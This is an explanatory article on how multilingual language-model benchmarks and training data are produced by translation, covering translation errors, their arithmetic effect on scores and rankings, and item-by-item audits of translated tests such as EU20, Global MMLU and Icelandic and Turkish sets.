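# Translated training and test data for multilingual language models: errors, translator pay and checking

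## How and why tests and training data are translated

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a text, which lets it answer questions and follow instructions. Developers measure these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers. The score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. Most established benchmarks are in English, so to test a model in Bengali or Yoruba, developers mostly translate an English benchmark. They make much of their training data for such languages the same way. A translated benchmark differs from a native benchmark, whose questions people wrote in the language being tested. Translators work from a source language into a target language.

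Seven tests recur in research on the subject:

- MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding): about 14,000 four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law.
- ARC: multiple-choice science questions from grade-school exams. It has nothing to do with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.
- GSM8K: grade-school word problems in arithmetic, with a number as the answer.
- HellaSwag: the start of a description of an everyday scene, with four continuations, of which one makes sense.
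- TruthfulQA: questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods.
- Winogrande: a sentence with a gap and two candidates to fill it, where only common sense decides. "The trophy did not fit in the suitcase because the ___ was too small" is the classic pattern.
- XNLI: pairs of sentences, where the model has to decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its makers had professional translators put English pairs into 14 other languages, so XNLI is itself a translated benchmark.

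### Why developers translate

Writing a new test of MMLU's size in forty languages would take subject experts in each language, while a translation program needs only the English file. In *Multilingual European Language Models*, a survey of seven benchmarks, Barth and Rehm (2025) give low cost and speed as reasons for automatic translation. They add that the scores are comparable across languages, since every language gets the same questions. Scores on native benchmarks are not comparable in this way. INCLUDE, for example, draws on local exams in 44 languages, so a lower score in one language may only mean that its exams were harder.

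Translated tests are comparable across languages only if the translation has kept the questions the same. Barth and Rehm withdraw much of their claim of comparability later in the survey, where they argue that automatic translation cannot guarantee a comparison across languages unless people validate the result.

Training data, by contrast, is translated because low-resource languages have little digital text available for training models. The shortage is worst for the specialised material that turns a raw model into an assistant, such as instructions paired with good answers. English has plenty of this material, and translating it is the quickest way to get some in Lithuanian or Sinhala. Projects often translate both training data and tests. Okapi, a 2023 project to train models to follow instructions in many languages, also translated MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA into 26 of them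 to evaluate its models.

Training data and tests need different handling. For *Recovered in Translation*, Yukhymenko, Alexandrov and Vechev (2026) built a translation tool with one mode for datasets and another for benchmarks. Ordinary training text can be translated more or less as it stands, but a benchmark question and its answer options depend on each other, and the translation has to preserve that dependence.

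### One question through the pipeline

A team might, for example, want to translate this invented ARC-style question into Spanish: "A plant takes in most of its water through its…", with the options leaves, stem, roots and flowers.

By picking a source benchmark, the team has already decided what the questions will be about, whoever translates them. A question about roots still works well in another language, but some questions do not. MMLU, for example, has whole subjects on US history and US law, as Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global MMLU*.

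Teams can then translate the text in four ways. They can use a translation engine such as Google Translate or DeepL, prompt a general language model, pay a person to translate from scratch, or have a person correct a machine's draft, which is called post-editing. The best-known translated datasets differ mainly in translation method. Translators' pay for this work varies widely.

| Set | English tests | Target languages | Translator |
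|---|---|---|---|
| Okapi (2023) | MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA | 26 | ChatGPT |
| EU20 (2024) | The same four and GSM8K | 20 | DeepL, with no validation by human translators |
| MMMLU (2024) | MMLU | 14 | Professional translators |
| Global MMLU (2024) | MMLU | 41 | Google Translate with some post-editing; MMMLU's text for ten languages |
| MuBench (2025) | MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande and others | 61 | Automated pipeline; experts evaluated 30,000 items in 15 languages |
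| *Recovered in Translation* (2026) | MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande | 8 | Language model that improves or ranks its own drafts |

How a team enters text into translation software matters as much as which software it uses. If the question and each answer option are translated separately, the software may lack the context to tell that "leaves" refers to parts of a plant, and may translate it into Spanish as *se va*, "goes away". Yukhymenko and colleagues traced common flaws in existing sets to this practice, and found that it had caused grammatical mismatches in the Ukrainian part of Global MMLU. They recommend translating the question and options together in one prompt.

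Even that does not prevent every problem. In the Winogrande pattern above, the Spanish for "too small" has to agree in gender with the missing noun. *Maleta* (suitcase) is feminine and *trofeo* (trophy) is masculine, so a translator who writes *pequeña* reveals the answer, and the question no longer tests common sense even though each word is correct. Yukhymenko and colleagues warn that translation can leak answers this way in MMLU and HellaSwag too.

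Opinion has shifted quickly on whether translation engines or language models translate better. In 2024 Singh and colleagues chose Google Translate for all their languages because it did better than the alternatives on low-resource languages. In their own comparison, it beat GPT-3.5 in every subject on a measure of overlap with reference translations. They were also concerned that language models tend to favour text they have generated themselves, so a test translated by GPT might give GPT an advantage. In 2026 Yukhymenko and colleagues wrote that current language models outperform the classic engines. In their preferred method, especially for sentence-level traps, a model writes several drafts, and a judge model ranks them over several rounds and then corrects the winner. Each draft appears once in every position because judge models favour whichever draft comes first. The improvement is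 probably real, since it also appears on standard translation tests. But part of the evidence comes from a language model acting as judge, so self-preference remains a concern.

Someone may then check the Spanish text. Some teams use quality estimation (automatic scoring of a translation without a human reference translation), and others use review by fluent speakers who had no part in the work. No human translators validated the EU20 text, but its developers manually checked samples with unexpectedly low scores on COMET, an automatic quality measure, and found error rates of up to 2.3%. Barth and Rehm, who report this figure, suggest a loop in which software scores each translation and redoes the weak ones until they pass a threshold.

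Scoring is the simplest step. The evaluation software presents the Spanish question, often after five solved examples, and records which option the model picks. The software can compare the probabilities that an open model assigns to the four options, but with a closed model it has to read the letter that the model writes. Random guessing gets about 25% right. The team repeats this for all the questions and languages, then compares the percentages of correct answers.

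### Errors, inherited flaws and translationese

Several different things can be wrong with the Spanish question, and they call for different repairs.

Translating "leaves" as *se va* is a translation error, which is a fault that the translation introduced, such as a changed meaning or broken grammar. The error here is in a wrong option, so a model can still pick the correct answer, "roots", perhaps more easily than before. If "roots" had been translated as nonsense, a model with perfect Spanish could get the question wrong.

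A source-side flaw is an error in the original text. If an English file has "rots" where it should have "roots", a literal translation engine writes *se pudre* ("decays") and keeps the error. An attentive translator writes *raíces* ("roots"), which makes the Spanish question better than the English one. Comparisons between languages usually assume, sometimes wrongly, that the original is correct.

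In the strict sense, translationese means traits that distinguish correct translated text from text first written in the language. For example, *Una planta toma la mayor parte de su agua a través de sus raíces* is correct Spanish but follows the English almost word for word. A Spanish schoolbook would more likely have *Las plantas absorben el agua por las raíces*, with a different verb and no possessives. Some researchers use the word more loosely. Singh and colleagues apply it to translation artefacts, a broader term for any unintended effect of translation on a dataset or score, whether from errors or style. Barth and Rehm think that translationese usually makes an evaluation worse but could also help some models, though they do not measure either effect.

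### Three explanations of a low score

A Telugu translation of MMLU is meant to detect whether a model is weak in Telugu. If a model scores 92% in English and 75% in Telugu, the natural conclusion is that it has seen little Telugu text, and that it misreads questions or fails to recall in Telugu what it can recall in English.

The model may also have lost points because the translation damaged the questions. A Telugu speaker who knows the subject would then struggle with them too, so the lower score would be weak evidence about the model.

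The remaining possible explanation for the gap is that the questions are about another culture. One MMLU subject, Moral Scenarios, has an instruction that refers to moral standards in the US, and even a flawless Telugu translation still refers to them. The subject matter alone cannot create a gap, because it is the same in both versions, but it can widen one if the model learned the relevant facts only from English text and cannot retrieve them in Telugu. The larger problem is that the score can mislead the model's Telugu-speaking users, because a model could do well on American law in Telugu and know nothing about Indian law, or the reverse.

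A low score on a test translated into Telugu doesn't by itself show whether the model needs more Telugu training data or the test needs a better translation or different questions. To find out, researchers can, for example, ask Telugu speakers to read each failed question, have the same questions translated again, or compare the results with those from a benchmark originally written in Telugu.

### Which translated tests developers report in 2026

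The large developers still rely on translations of MMLU. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives an average of 94.0% on Global MMLU across 42 languages, including English, and 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in English and ten Indian languages. MMMLU comes from OpenAI, which described it in the system card for its o1 model. Google DeepMind reports 88.4% on MMMLU for the 31-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4, its open-weight model of April 2026. Kellogg's *Gemini 3 model card leaked* (2025) transcribes a score of 91.8% on multilingual questions for the larger Gemini 3 Pro, of November 2025, under a label that reads MMLU but evidently stands for MMMLU. It also lists 93.4% on Global PIQA, a common-sense test that speakers wrote in their own languages.

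Anthropic and Google report scores on the same English exam, but they use quite different translations of it. Professional translators produced the MMMLU translations in all 14 languages. Global MMLU reused ten of these translations and started from Google Translate for its other 31 languages. Paid reviewers then post-edited part of the text in Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish. Volunteers did the same in eleven more languages, where a language needed only 50 human-translated questions to qualify. No one edited the translations in the remaining 16. By Singh and colleagues' totals, reviewers looked at about 20,500 of some 435,000 machine-translated questions, or just under 5%, and changed 7,565.

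*Global MMLU*'s use of machine translation is disclosed but easy to miss. The test's page on the website of Cohere, which led the project, is headed "Human-verified multilingual evaluation at scale" and mentions further down that the full set mixes human and machine translation. The human-verified version is a smaller "Lite" set, now in 23 languages. Anthropic names Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa as examples of the low-resource languages that the full test covers. Professional translators produced the Yoruba questions, but the Igbo and Chichewa questions, as first released, are unedited Google Translate output.

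An average over 42 languages combines all of this into one score, and models' scores are now close together. Fable 5.1 is 0.4 points ahead of its predecessor, Fable 5, on Global MMLU, based on a single run. Only six answers in a hundred are still marked wrong, and those six include the model's own mistakes, errors in the English original and errors introduced by translation.

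## What translation errors do to a score: the arithmetic

How far translation errors lower a score depends on how many questions they damage and on how often a model still gets a damaged question right. Let *e* be the share of items that the translation has damaged. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, meaning the share of items it would get right if the whole translation were sound. Finally, let *q* be the share of damaged items on which the model's answer still matches the answer key. The measured score is an average of *a* and *q*, weighted by the number of items each applies to:

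score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *q*

Subtracting the score from the true accuracy gives the loss:

loss = *e* × (*a* − *q*)

Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 90% takes a four-option test of 1,000 questions, and translation errors have made 100 of them unintelligible. The model gets 810 of the other 900 questions right. It can only guess on the unintelligible ones, and gets about 25 of them right. Its score is therefore about 83.5%, which is 6.5 percentage points below its true accuracy. The numbers in this example, and in others that don't name a real model, are invented for illustration.

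The formula also applies to errors that don't come from translation. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) uses the same weighted average for image-recognition tests in which some pictures had the wrong label.

### What the formula assumes

The formula assumes the damaged questions are no harder than the rest, which may be wrong. Long, wordy questions give a translator more chances to make mistakes, and models may find them harder even when they are translated well. If the model above would have got only 70 of the 100 damaged questions right in a good translation, its true accuracy is 88% and the damage has lowered its score by 4.5 points.

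It also treats every item as either damaged or sound, whereas real errors range from a clumsy preposition to a missing "not", so the values of *e* and *q* depend on what counts as damage. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, had language models mark errors in the EU20 translations and estimated the overall loss with the same kind of product. GPT-5.2 marked at least one error in about 63% of cases, but a marked error was associated with a drop of only 6.8 points in the chance of a correct answer, giving an overall loss of about 4.3 points. If every damaged question were unintelligible, as in the example above, damage to fewer than 7% of the items would produce the same loss, so an error rate is hard to interpret without its *q*.

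The score alone isn't enough to work out the model's accuracy or the share of ruined test items. A score of 83.5% could come from a 90% model on a test with a tenth of its items ruined, or from an 83.5% model on a flawless test.

### More questions reduce noise but not bias

Scores also vary by chance, because a different set of similar questions would have given a slightly different result. The standard error is the typical size of this variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives it as √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*) for a score *s* on *n* right-or-wrong questions. For a score of 83.5% on 500 questions, it is 1.7 points. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, here from 80.2% to 86.8%.

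With 14,000 questions, the size of MMLU, the standard error falls to 0.3 points and the interval narrows to between 82.9% and 84.1%. The true accuracy of 90% lies outside both intervals. If the same process translates the additional questions, it damages a tenth of those too, so the loss stays at 6.5 points however long the test is, and a narrow interval is no evidence that the translated score is right.

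Adding languages reduces even the random error by less than the number of questions suggests. MGSM (Multilingual Grade School Math) consists of 250 GSM8K problems that professional translators put into ten languages. That makes 2,500 questions, but a model that fails a problem in French is likely to fail it in Thai too. For real results on MGSM, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all the questions as independent, and 1.62 points after allowing for the repetition. When literal translations keep a flaw in the source text, it also recurs in each language, so averaging over forty languages does not reduce its effect.

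### A false gap between languages

Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 85% in two languages and gets 25% of damaged questions right by guessing. If translation damaged 2% of the questions in one language and 15% in the other, the measured scores would be 83.8% and 76%. The 7.8-point gap is the difference between the two error rates (0.13) multiplied by the 60 points between 85% and 25%. Someone who mistook this gap for a difference in ability might pay for more training data in the second language, which would not fix the damaged test questions.

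Real cases are harder to interpret than this one, because translation software tends to be worst in languages with little digital text, where language models also tend to be weakest. Translation errors and real weakness in the model will therefore often lower scores in the same languages.

French is not such a language, so a large gap between English and French scores on MGSM was suspicious. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. More than half of the gap came from the scoring software, which read the French "2.000" (two thousand) as 2. Improving how the software read numbers raised the French score to 90.0% and left the English score unchanged. After the team also replaced faulty questions, GPT-5 scored 98.4% in French and 99.6% in English, a difference of three questions in 250.

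Those final scores are probably a little too high. The team looked for faults mainly in questions that most strong models had got wrong, and retranslated or reworded those that the models still could not solve. It also changed 22 of the English originals. None of this affects the ten points that came from reading numbers properly.

### When a ranking survives

People choosing between models may not mind if all the scores are too low, as long as the better model still scores higher. It will if every model does equally badly on the damaged questions. Suppose model A has a true accuracy of 90% and model B has 88%, and both can only guess on the 10% of test items that are damaged. A scores 83.5% and B scores 81.7%, so the order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.8.

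Now suppose that B is good at working out what a garbled question was meant to be, and gets 60% of the damaged ones right. B then scores 85.2% and overtakes A, although A would do better on a sound translation. In general, B overtakes A when

*e* × (*q* of B − *q* of A) > (1 − *e*) × (*a* of A − *a* of B)

If 10% of items are damaged and A's true lead is 2 points, B must score more than 18 points higher than A on the damaged items to outscore it overall. If only 2% are damaged, B needs a margin of more than 98 points on those items, which is practically impossible. The measured gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 on Global MMLU is 0.4 points. If A's true lead is that small and 5% of items are damaged, B needs a margin of just over 7.6 points on the damaged items.

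Anything that shifts models' scores unequally can reorder models whose scores are close. In *Whose Gold?* (2026), replacing expert judges with crowd workers shifted six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points. Two adjacent models swap places only if their shifts differ by more than the gap between their win rates. For shifts of this size, the estimated chance that at least one model changes place is 28% on a leaderboard of six evenly spaced models and 86% on one of ten. Translation errors would give different percentages, but they should also reorder crowded leaderboards more often.

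It is less clear whether *q* differs much between models. Thellmann and colleagues predicted how eight models would rank without translation errors and found almost the same order as with them. They infer that errors act as a roughly uniform penalty. This is weak evidence, because their regression has a single error effect shared by all eight models, so they could hardly have found a penalty that differed between models.

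Studies of other kinds of fault have found large differences. Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 image-recognition models on test pictures that had wrong labels, then ranked them again after people had corrected the labels. NASNet fell from first to 29th, and ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The ranking on the whole test barely changed, as the formula would predict, because these pictures made up only about 3% of it.

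In a more recent example, *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists looked for faults in six physics tests written in English. On one of them, PHYBench, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 26.5%, the lowest of three models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 46.5%. After the corrections, both scored about 90%. Most of the faults were in scoring software that rejected correct answers written in an unexpected form, so a model's *q* could depend on how it wrote a fraction. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, so removing the faulty ones helped that model most.

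### Below chance, and above the true accuracy

A translation error can push a model's accuracy on an item below chance. Suppose a translator drops the "not" from "Which of these animals is not a mammal?", with the options trout, whale, bat and dog. The answer key still lists trout, so a model that understands the translation will choose one of the three mammals and always be marked wrong, while a model that guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. If *q* is zero, damage to 10% of the items lowers a 90% model's score by 9 points instead of 6.5. Peter and colleagues found a dropped "not" in the German MGSM, where a question about how many girls are not in the scouts had become a question about how many are.

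In arithmetic problems the answer is a number, so guesses are almost never right and an error that changes the answer removes nearly the whole of *a*. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, traced a set of zero scores to an error of this kind. In two versions of an English problem about spotted dogs, a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations leave out the spots. In the translated text 11% of the animals are spotted, while the answer key says 89%. All twelve models scored zero on these items in both languages, including three that got more than 67% of the whole test right. The Bengali answers were typically 11%, which was correct for the translated question.

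At the other extreme, an obvious error may not lower the score at all. The German MGSM also has a problem in which "Tuesday" became "Thursday", which strictly speaking makes it unsolvable. Most models still gave the intended answer, and Peter and colleagues noticed the error only when they read the question. A careful proofreader would count it towards *e*, but *q* for such items is close to *a*.

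A translation error can even raise a score if it gives the answer away, as *pequeña* does in the suitcase example. Yukhymenko and colleagues show a real case from MuBench's Ukrainian Winogrande, where a neuter verb ending fits the option "bed" but not "blanket". Length could also give the answer away, for example if a translator took more care over the correct option and made it noticeably longer than the others.

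Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 70% on a two-option test. If translation errors give away the answer to a tenth of the items and the model gets 95% of those right, it scores 72.5%. Grammatical endings can also point to the wrong option, which can cancel out the gain. If half of the damaged items point to the right option and the model gets 95% of them right, while the other half point to the wrong option and it gets 45% right, it scores exactly 70%, even though a tenth of the test no longer measures common sense.

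### Why errors matter more near 100%

A few damaged questions matter much more when models fail almost none of the test than when they fail half of it. Suppose 2% of questions are damaged and models guess at random among four options on those questions. The damaged questions then produce about 1.5 wrong answers per hundred questions on the test, however good the model is.

| True accuracy | Measured score | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of wrong answers on damaged items |
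|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49.5% | 50.5 | 3% |
| 90% | 88.7% | 11.3 | 13% |
| 98% | 96.5% | 3.5 | 43% |
| 100% | 98.5% | 1.5 | 100% |

A perfect model gets 98.5% on this test. A model that scores clearly higher must be matching the answer key on damaged questions more often than chance. It may be able to infer the intended question, or the English original and its answer may have been in its training data.

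Fable 5.1 gets six in every hundred Global MMLU items wrong. If 5% of the items were damaged and models guessed at them, nearly four of those six wrong answers would be on damaged items.

English tests have already reached this stage. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) rechecked questions from fifteen older benchmarks on which models score highly. In most of them, faulty questions or answer keys accounted for more than half of the models' failures. In the physics audit, Ansari and colleagues attributed 148 of 152 apparent failures on three of the tests to faults in the tests or their scoring software.

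Some of the remaining failures are real model errors. After Vendrow and colleagues removed the faulty items, no model of early 2025 got everything right on most of the benchmarks, and some failed very simple questions. The count of faults was, if anything, too low, because the team inspected only questions that at least one model got wrong. It would have missed an error like the German "Thursday" whenever every model still gave the expected answer.

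## Audits that read translated tests item by item

Scores alone do not show how many items a translation has damaged, so people or language models audit the test by reading its items, often alongside the English original, and recording what is wrong. Their estimates of the share of faulty items range from 1% to 100%, partly because some tests are much worse than others and partly because auditors differ in what they count as a fault.

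### Faults in real items

The table gives a real example of each main kind of fault. The mistranslated name comes from *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* (Plaza, Melero and colleagues, 2024), and Thellmann and colleagues collected the other examples from the EU20 translations.

| Kind of fault | English original | Translation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense of a word | "Wrong" (of an action) | French *faux*, "false" | A moral judgment becomes a factual one |
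| Changed quantity | "shorter distance" | Danish *kortere tid*, "shorter time" | Stopping distance becomes stopping time |
| Reversed meaning | "without resolve" | Slovenian for "with decision" | A statement in a history question means the opposite |
| Changed unit | "2 miles" | Danish *3 km* | The number in an arithmetic problem changes, but the answer key stays the same |
| Translated name | John Constable | Spanish *Juan Alguacil* | The correct option no longer names the painter |
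| Structural damage | "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" | Slovenian *Ni napačno, ni napačno*, twice | Two of the four options are identical |
| Source-side flaw | "terrestrial plants" (for "planets") | German *terrestrische Pflanzen* | The English typo survives |

Several of these translations read well. A Danish speaker who sees "shorter time" without the English has no reason to suspect an error, so a judge who checks only for fluency will miss it.

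How much an error matters can depend on what the question tests. A French medical question describes a 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts, and later calls him *cette patiente*, a female patient. The wrong gender would be a small slip in most texts, but here it changes the diagnosis. Some errors look worse than they are. A Romanian problem about the price of nuts changes pounds to kilograms throughout, and Thellmann and colleagues count the calculation as invalid. But if the units changed in both the prices and the amounts, the answer is the same number.

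Software also gets names wrong when it adapts a text for local readers. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) describes an Icelandic science question in which Louis Pasteur, who reduced the bacteria in milk, was renamed Louis Guðmundsson.

Structural damage is the easiest kind for software to detect because it affects an item's format. Auditors have found duplicated options, empty options, and an Icelandic item that consists of the word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

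Anyone who read only the German would probably take "plants" for a translation error. Translation can also remove a flaw in the English, as when a Danish ARC item turned the clumsy "rate of speed" into plain "speed". Some items cannot be translated adequately. One MMLU question asks what the "American multiplication table" was, a phrase for the growth of the US population. GPT-4 got it right in English and wrong in two Spanish versions, and Plaza and colleagues point out that Spanish has no equivalent phrase.

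### Marking errors with MQM

Auditors who want more than a yes or no for each item can use MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), a scheme for marking each translation error by place, type and severity. In the shortened version that Thellmann and colleagues used, a judge works through an item as follows:

1. Decide whether the translation is free of errors.
2. If it isn't, highlight the wrong words. In the French moral question, that is just *faux*.
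3. Choose a type. Accuracy errors include mistranslations, omissions, additions and untranslated words. Fluency errors include bad grammar, misspellings and awkward phrasing. *Faux* is a mistranslation.
4. Choose a severity. An error is major if it changes the meaning or could mislead a reader, and minor if the meaning mostly survives. *Faux* is major.
5. Highlight the corresponding English, here "Wrong". An omission leaves nothing to highlight in the translation, so the judge marks it only in the English.
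6. Correct the translation with as few changes as possible, and confirm that no important error is still unmarked.

Many projects then add up penalty points, for example five for a major error and one for a minor one. Thellmann and colleagues instead worked with the highlighted stretches of text, which they call error spans.

MQM measures errors in the translated text, so its scores don't always show whether a test question still works. In the German problem where "Tuesday" became "Thursday", an MQM judge would mark a major error, although most models still gave the intended answer. An MQM judge would not mark the Spanish *pequeña* in the suitcase example, because it is correct Spanish, even though it gives away the missing noun.

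### How many items are faulty

The audit with the most languages, *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, 2026), used three language models instead of human judges. The models marked errors in all five EU20 benchmarks, which DeepL had translated into 20 languages. In the table below, an item counts as faulty if at least two of the models marked an error in it.

In the audit by Ingimundarson and colleagues, three people with backgrounds in Icelandic linguistics and language technology labelled samples from 12 Icelandic tests as valid, flawed or severely flawed. For *Evaluating the Quality of Benchmark Datasets for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), Cengiz, Sever and colleagues recruited 31 annotators, most of them undergraduates, to check Turkish tests, and three annotators rated each item. *Evaluating the Elementary Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models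 with MultiQ* (2024) reports an earlier, simpler check in which native speakers marked machine-translated questions as correct or incorrect.

| Audit | Items | Judges | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU20 | Five benchmarks in 20 languages | Three language models, by majority | ARC 27%, MMLU 34%, TruthfulQA 35%, GSM8K 43%, HellaSwag 81% |
| Icelandic | 20 to 250 from each of 12 tests | Three experts | HellaSwag 100%, MMLU over 90%, ARC 80% in one translation and 45% in another |
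| Turkish | 100 from each of 17 datasets | Three annotators per item | 12 of the 17 datasets fell short on at least one of six criteria |
| MultiQ | 200 questions in 19 languages | Native speakers | 8% on average, from 1% in German and Italian to 40% in Tagalog |

The EU20 percentages are far above the error rates of up to 2.3% that the suite's developers had found in manual checks. Different definitions of an error probably explain much of the gap. But most of the errors the three models agreed on concerned accuracy, and they rated between 74% (ARC) and 88% (HellaSwag) of those as major. Error rates varied more by benchmark than by language, although the Latvian, Romanian and Bulgarian versions of HellaSwag were especially bad, with accuracy errors in around 70% of items.

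HellaSwag has the longest items of the five benchmarks, and its answer options are often sentence fragments, which DeepL translated poorly. Many of its wrong endings are also meant to be odd, so a judge could mistake an accurate translation of one for a bad translation. Such mistakes can't fully explain the poor results, because the Icelandic experts found no valid items among the 250 they read. They recommend discarding the Icelandic version.

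The Icelandic audit also includes two translations of ARC by the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts called 37% of the items severely flawed in one version and 7% in the other, so knowing which model translated a test is a poor guide to its quality. They found no severely flawed items in their sample of the Icelandic Winogrande, which people had translated and adapted. The makers of Belebele, a reading test in 122 languages, wrote that they had used no machine translation, but one Icelandic item offers *kalkúnn*, the bird, as an answer where the English has the country Turkey. Ingimundarson and colleagues conclude that the translators used machine translation at least some of the time.

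Cengiz and colleagues report that 70% of the 17 Turkish datasets they examined failed their quality standard, but this is not a translation error rate, because only some of the datasets are translations. Annotators rated 100 sampled items from each dataset on six criteria, which ranged from correct answers to fit with Turkish culture. To pass, a dataset needed at least 90 items to meet each criterion. One dataset that failed is a collection of Turkish tweets, which scored poorly on grammar, as expected for tweets. The two datasets that missed the threshold on all six criteria came from the Turkish edition of WikiHow. MMLU-Pro-TR, a harder version of MMLU that Gemini 1.5 Pro translated with human oversight, passed on all six. With 100 items, the standard error of a score near 90% is 3 points, so a different sample could have changed the result for some datasets near the threshold.

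MultiQ's low average reflects both simple questions and a lenient standard. Its judges accepted any translation with the right content, and several remarked that correct translations were often word-for-word versions that nobody would naturally say.

Before using language models, Thellmann and colleagues also ran a purely structural check of EU20. All the answer keys matched the English, and in each benchmark at most about 0.5% of the translated test questions were missing text. HellaSwag was again the worst, with an empty option in at least one language for 327 of its 10,042 questions. They also found two mistakes in the solved examples given to a model before each question. The translated ARC mixes examples from the test's easier and harder parts, while the English version keeps them apart, so comparisons with English are slightly unfair. HellaSwag's examples came from the test questions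 themselves, so for about one in 1,000 questions, the examples include the question being tested and its answer. This adds at most 0.08 points to a score.

### How well software finds errors

Professional annotation is expensive, so Thellmann and colleagues tested whether language models could do it. Professional translators or linguists marked 225 EU20 items with MQM, 25 in each of nine languages, including German, French, Estonian and Lithuanian. One professional worked on each language. Four language models then marked the same items, as did xCOMET-XXL, a program built to judge translations.

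They measured agreement with a score called F1, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of the program's marks that match a human mark, and recall is the share of the human marks that the program found. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a translator marks ten errors and a program marks six, five of which match the translator's. Precision is 5/6, recall is 5/10 and F1 is about .63. A program that highlighted every word separately would have high recall but poor precision, so its F1 would be low. Two marks count as a match here if they share at least 80% of the shorter one's characters. For example, a translator's 60-character mark and a program's 40-character mark match if they share 34 characters, because 34 is 85% of 40.

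| Program | F1 | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | .55 | .44 |
| xCOMET-XXL | .28 | .32 |
| Mistral-Large | .23 | .17 |
| GPT-4o-mini | .15 | .09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | .13 | .08 |

Going by these figures, roughly three-quarters of GPT-5.2's marks matched a translator's, compared with about a quarter of xCOMET-XXL's. GPT-5.2 is therefore useful for choosing which items a person should read first. But an item it leaves unmarked may still contain errors, because it missed more than half of what the translators marked.

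The larger audit used the three programs at the bottom of the table to judge EU20. On the 225 shared items, these programs marked 1.3 to 2.7 errors per item, while the translators marked about six. The percentages from the larger audit are therefore probably too low by the translators' standard.

Low agreement does not always mean that a program missed an error, since it may have marked slightly different words. Thellmann and colleagues also tested programs on 1,407 sentences with one known error each. For accuracy errors, Mistral-Large scored .34 when its mark had to match the error exactly, and .60 when the mark could extend up to three words or word fragments past the error on either side.

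GPT-5.2 did much better at deciding whether an item contained any error, with an F1 of .95, but a program that flagged every item would also score .95 if the translators had marked errors in 90% of them. Thellmann and colleagues also found that the five programs rarely agreed with each other on which items contained errors beyond what chance would produce. Their agreement was only .04, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

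Language models have been even weaker at judging fluency and culture. In the Turkish audit, for every criterion except technical terms, the majority verdict of three models matched the human majority on an average of less than 80% of items. The models were from 2024, and GPT-5.2's lead over GPT-4o-mini suggests that newer ones would do better.

### One judge per language

GPT-5.2's F1 ranged from .34 in French to .78 in Slovenian. The model is unlikely to be better at Slovenian than at French. The French translator may have had an unusual idea of what counts as an error, or the 25 French items may have been unusual. Only one translator judged the items in each language, so the results can't show which explanation is right.

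Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of agreement between people, so it is also unclear how good an F1 of .55 is. GPT-5.2 would be almost as good as a second translator if two professionals marking the same items reached only .6 with each other, but far behind if they reached .9.

Three judges rated each item in the Icelandic audit, and they often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached .74 on a grammar test but only .39 on one version of ARC, .31 on MMLU and .22 on HellaSwag. On HellaSwag they disagreed only about whether items were flawed or severely flawed, so the finding that none were valid stands. The judges knew which tests were machine translations, which may have made them stricter with those.

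Even professionals have trouble separating translation errors from faults in the English. About 8% of the spans that the translators marked in EU20 overlapped with a passage where GPT-5.2 had found something odd in the original. Some of these marks may be real translation errors, but others will be faults that the translation kept from the English.

### Quality estimation and the languages it has not seen

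Many programs that score translations automatically, a task called quality estimation, belong to a family called COMET. Each is built around an encoder, a neural network that has learned from text in many languages to represent sentences as lists of numbers. Developers train the program on translations that people have rated, until it can predict the rating from the numbers for the source and the translation. xCOMET-XXL, a large version, also marks the words it classifies as errors.

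xCOMET-XXL ranked the EU20 benchmarks in much the same order as the language models did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median score was .97 or .98 for ARC in every language and between .42 and .65 for HellaSwag. Within a single benchmark, longer translations also tended to get lower scores. Longer texts offer more opportunities for errors, but xCOMET-XXL may also score long texts lower than short ones of equal quality, and the scores don't distinguish between these two effects.

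Thellmann and colleagues compared EU20's unedited DeepL version of MMLU with Global MMLU in German, Spanish, French, Italian and Romanian, the languages for which they treat Global MMLU as human-edited. The DeepL version had the higher median score in all five, for example .91 against .88 in French. DeepL's translations may be better, or the scoring program may give higher scores to text that follows the English closely, and only people who read both versions could determine which.

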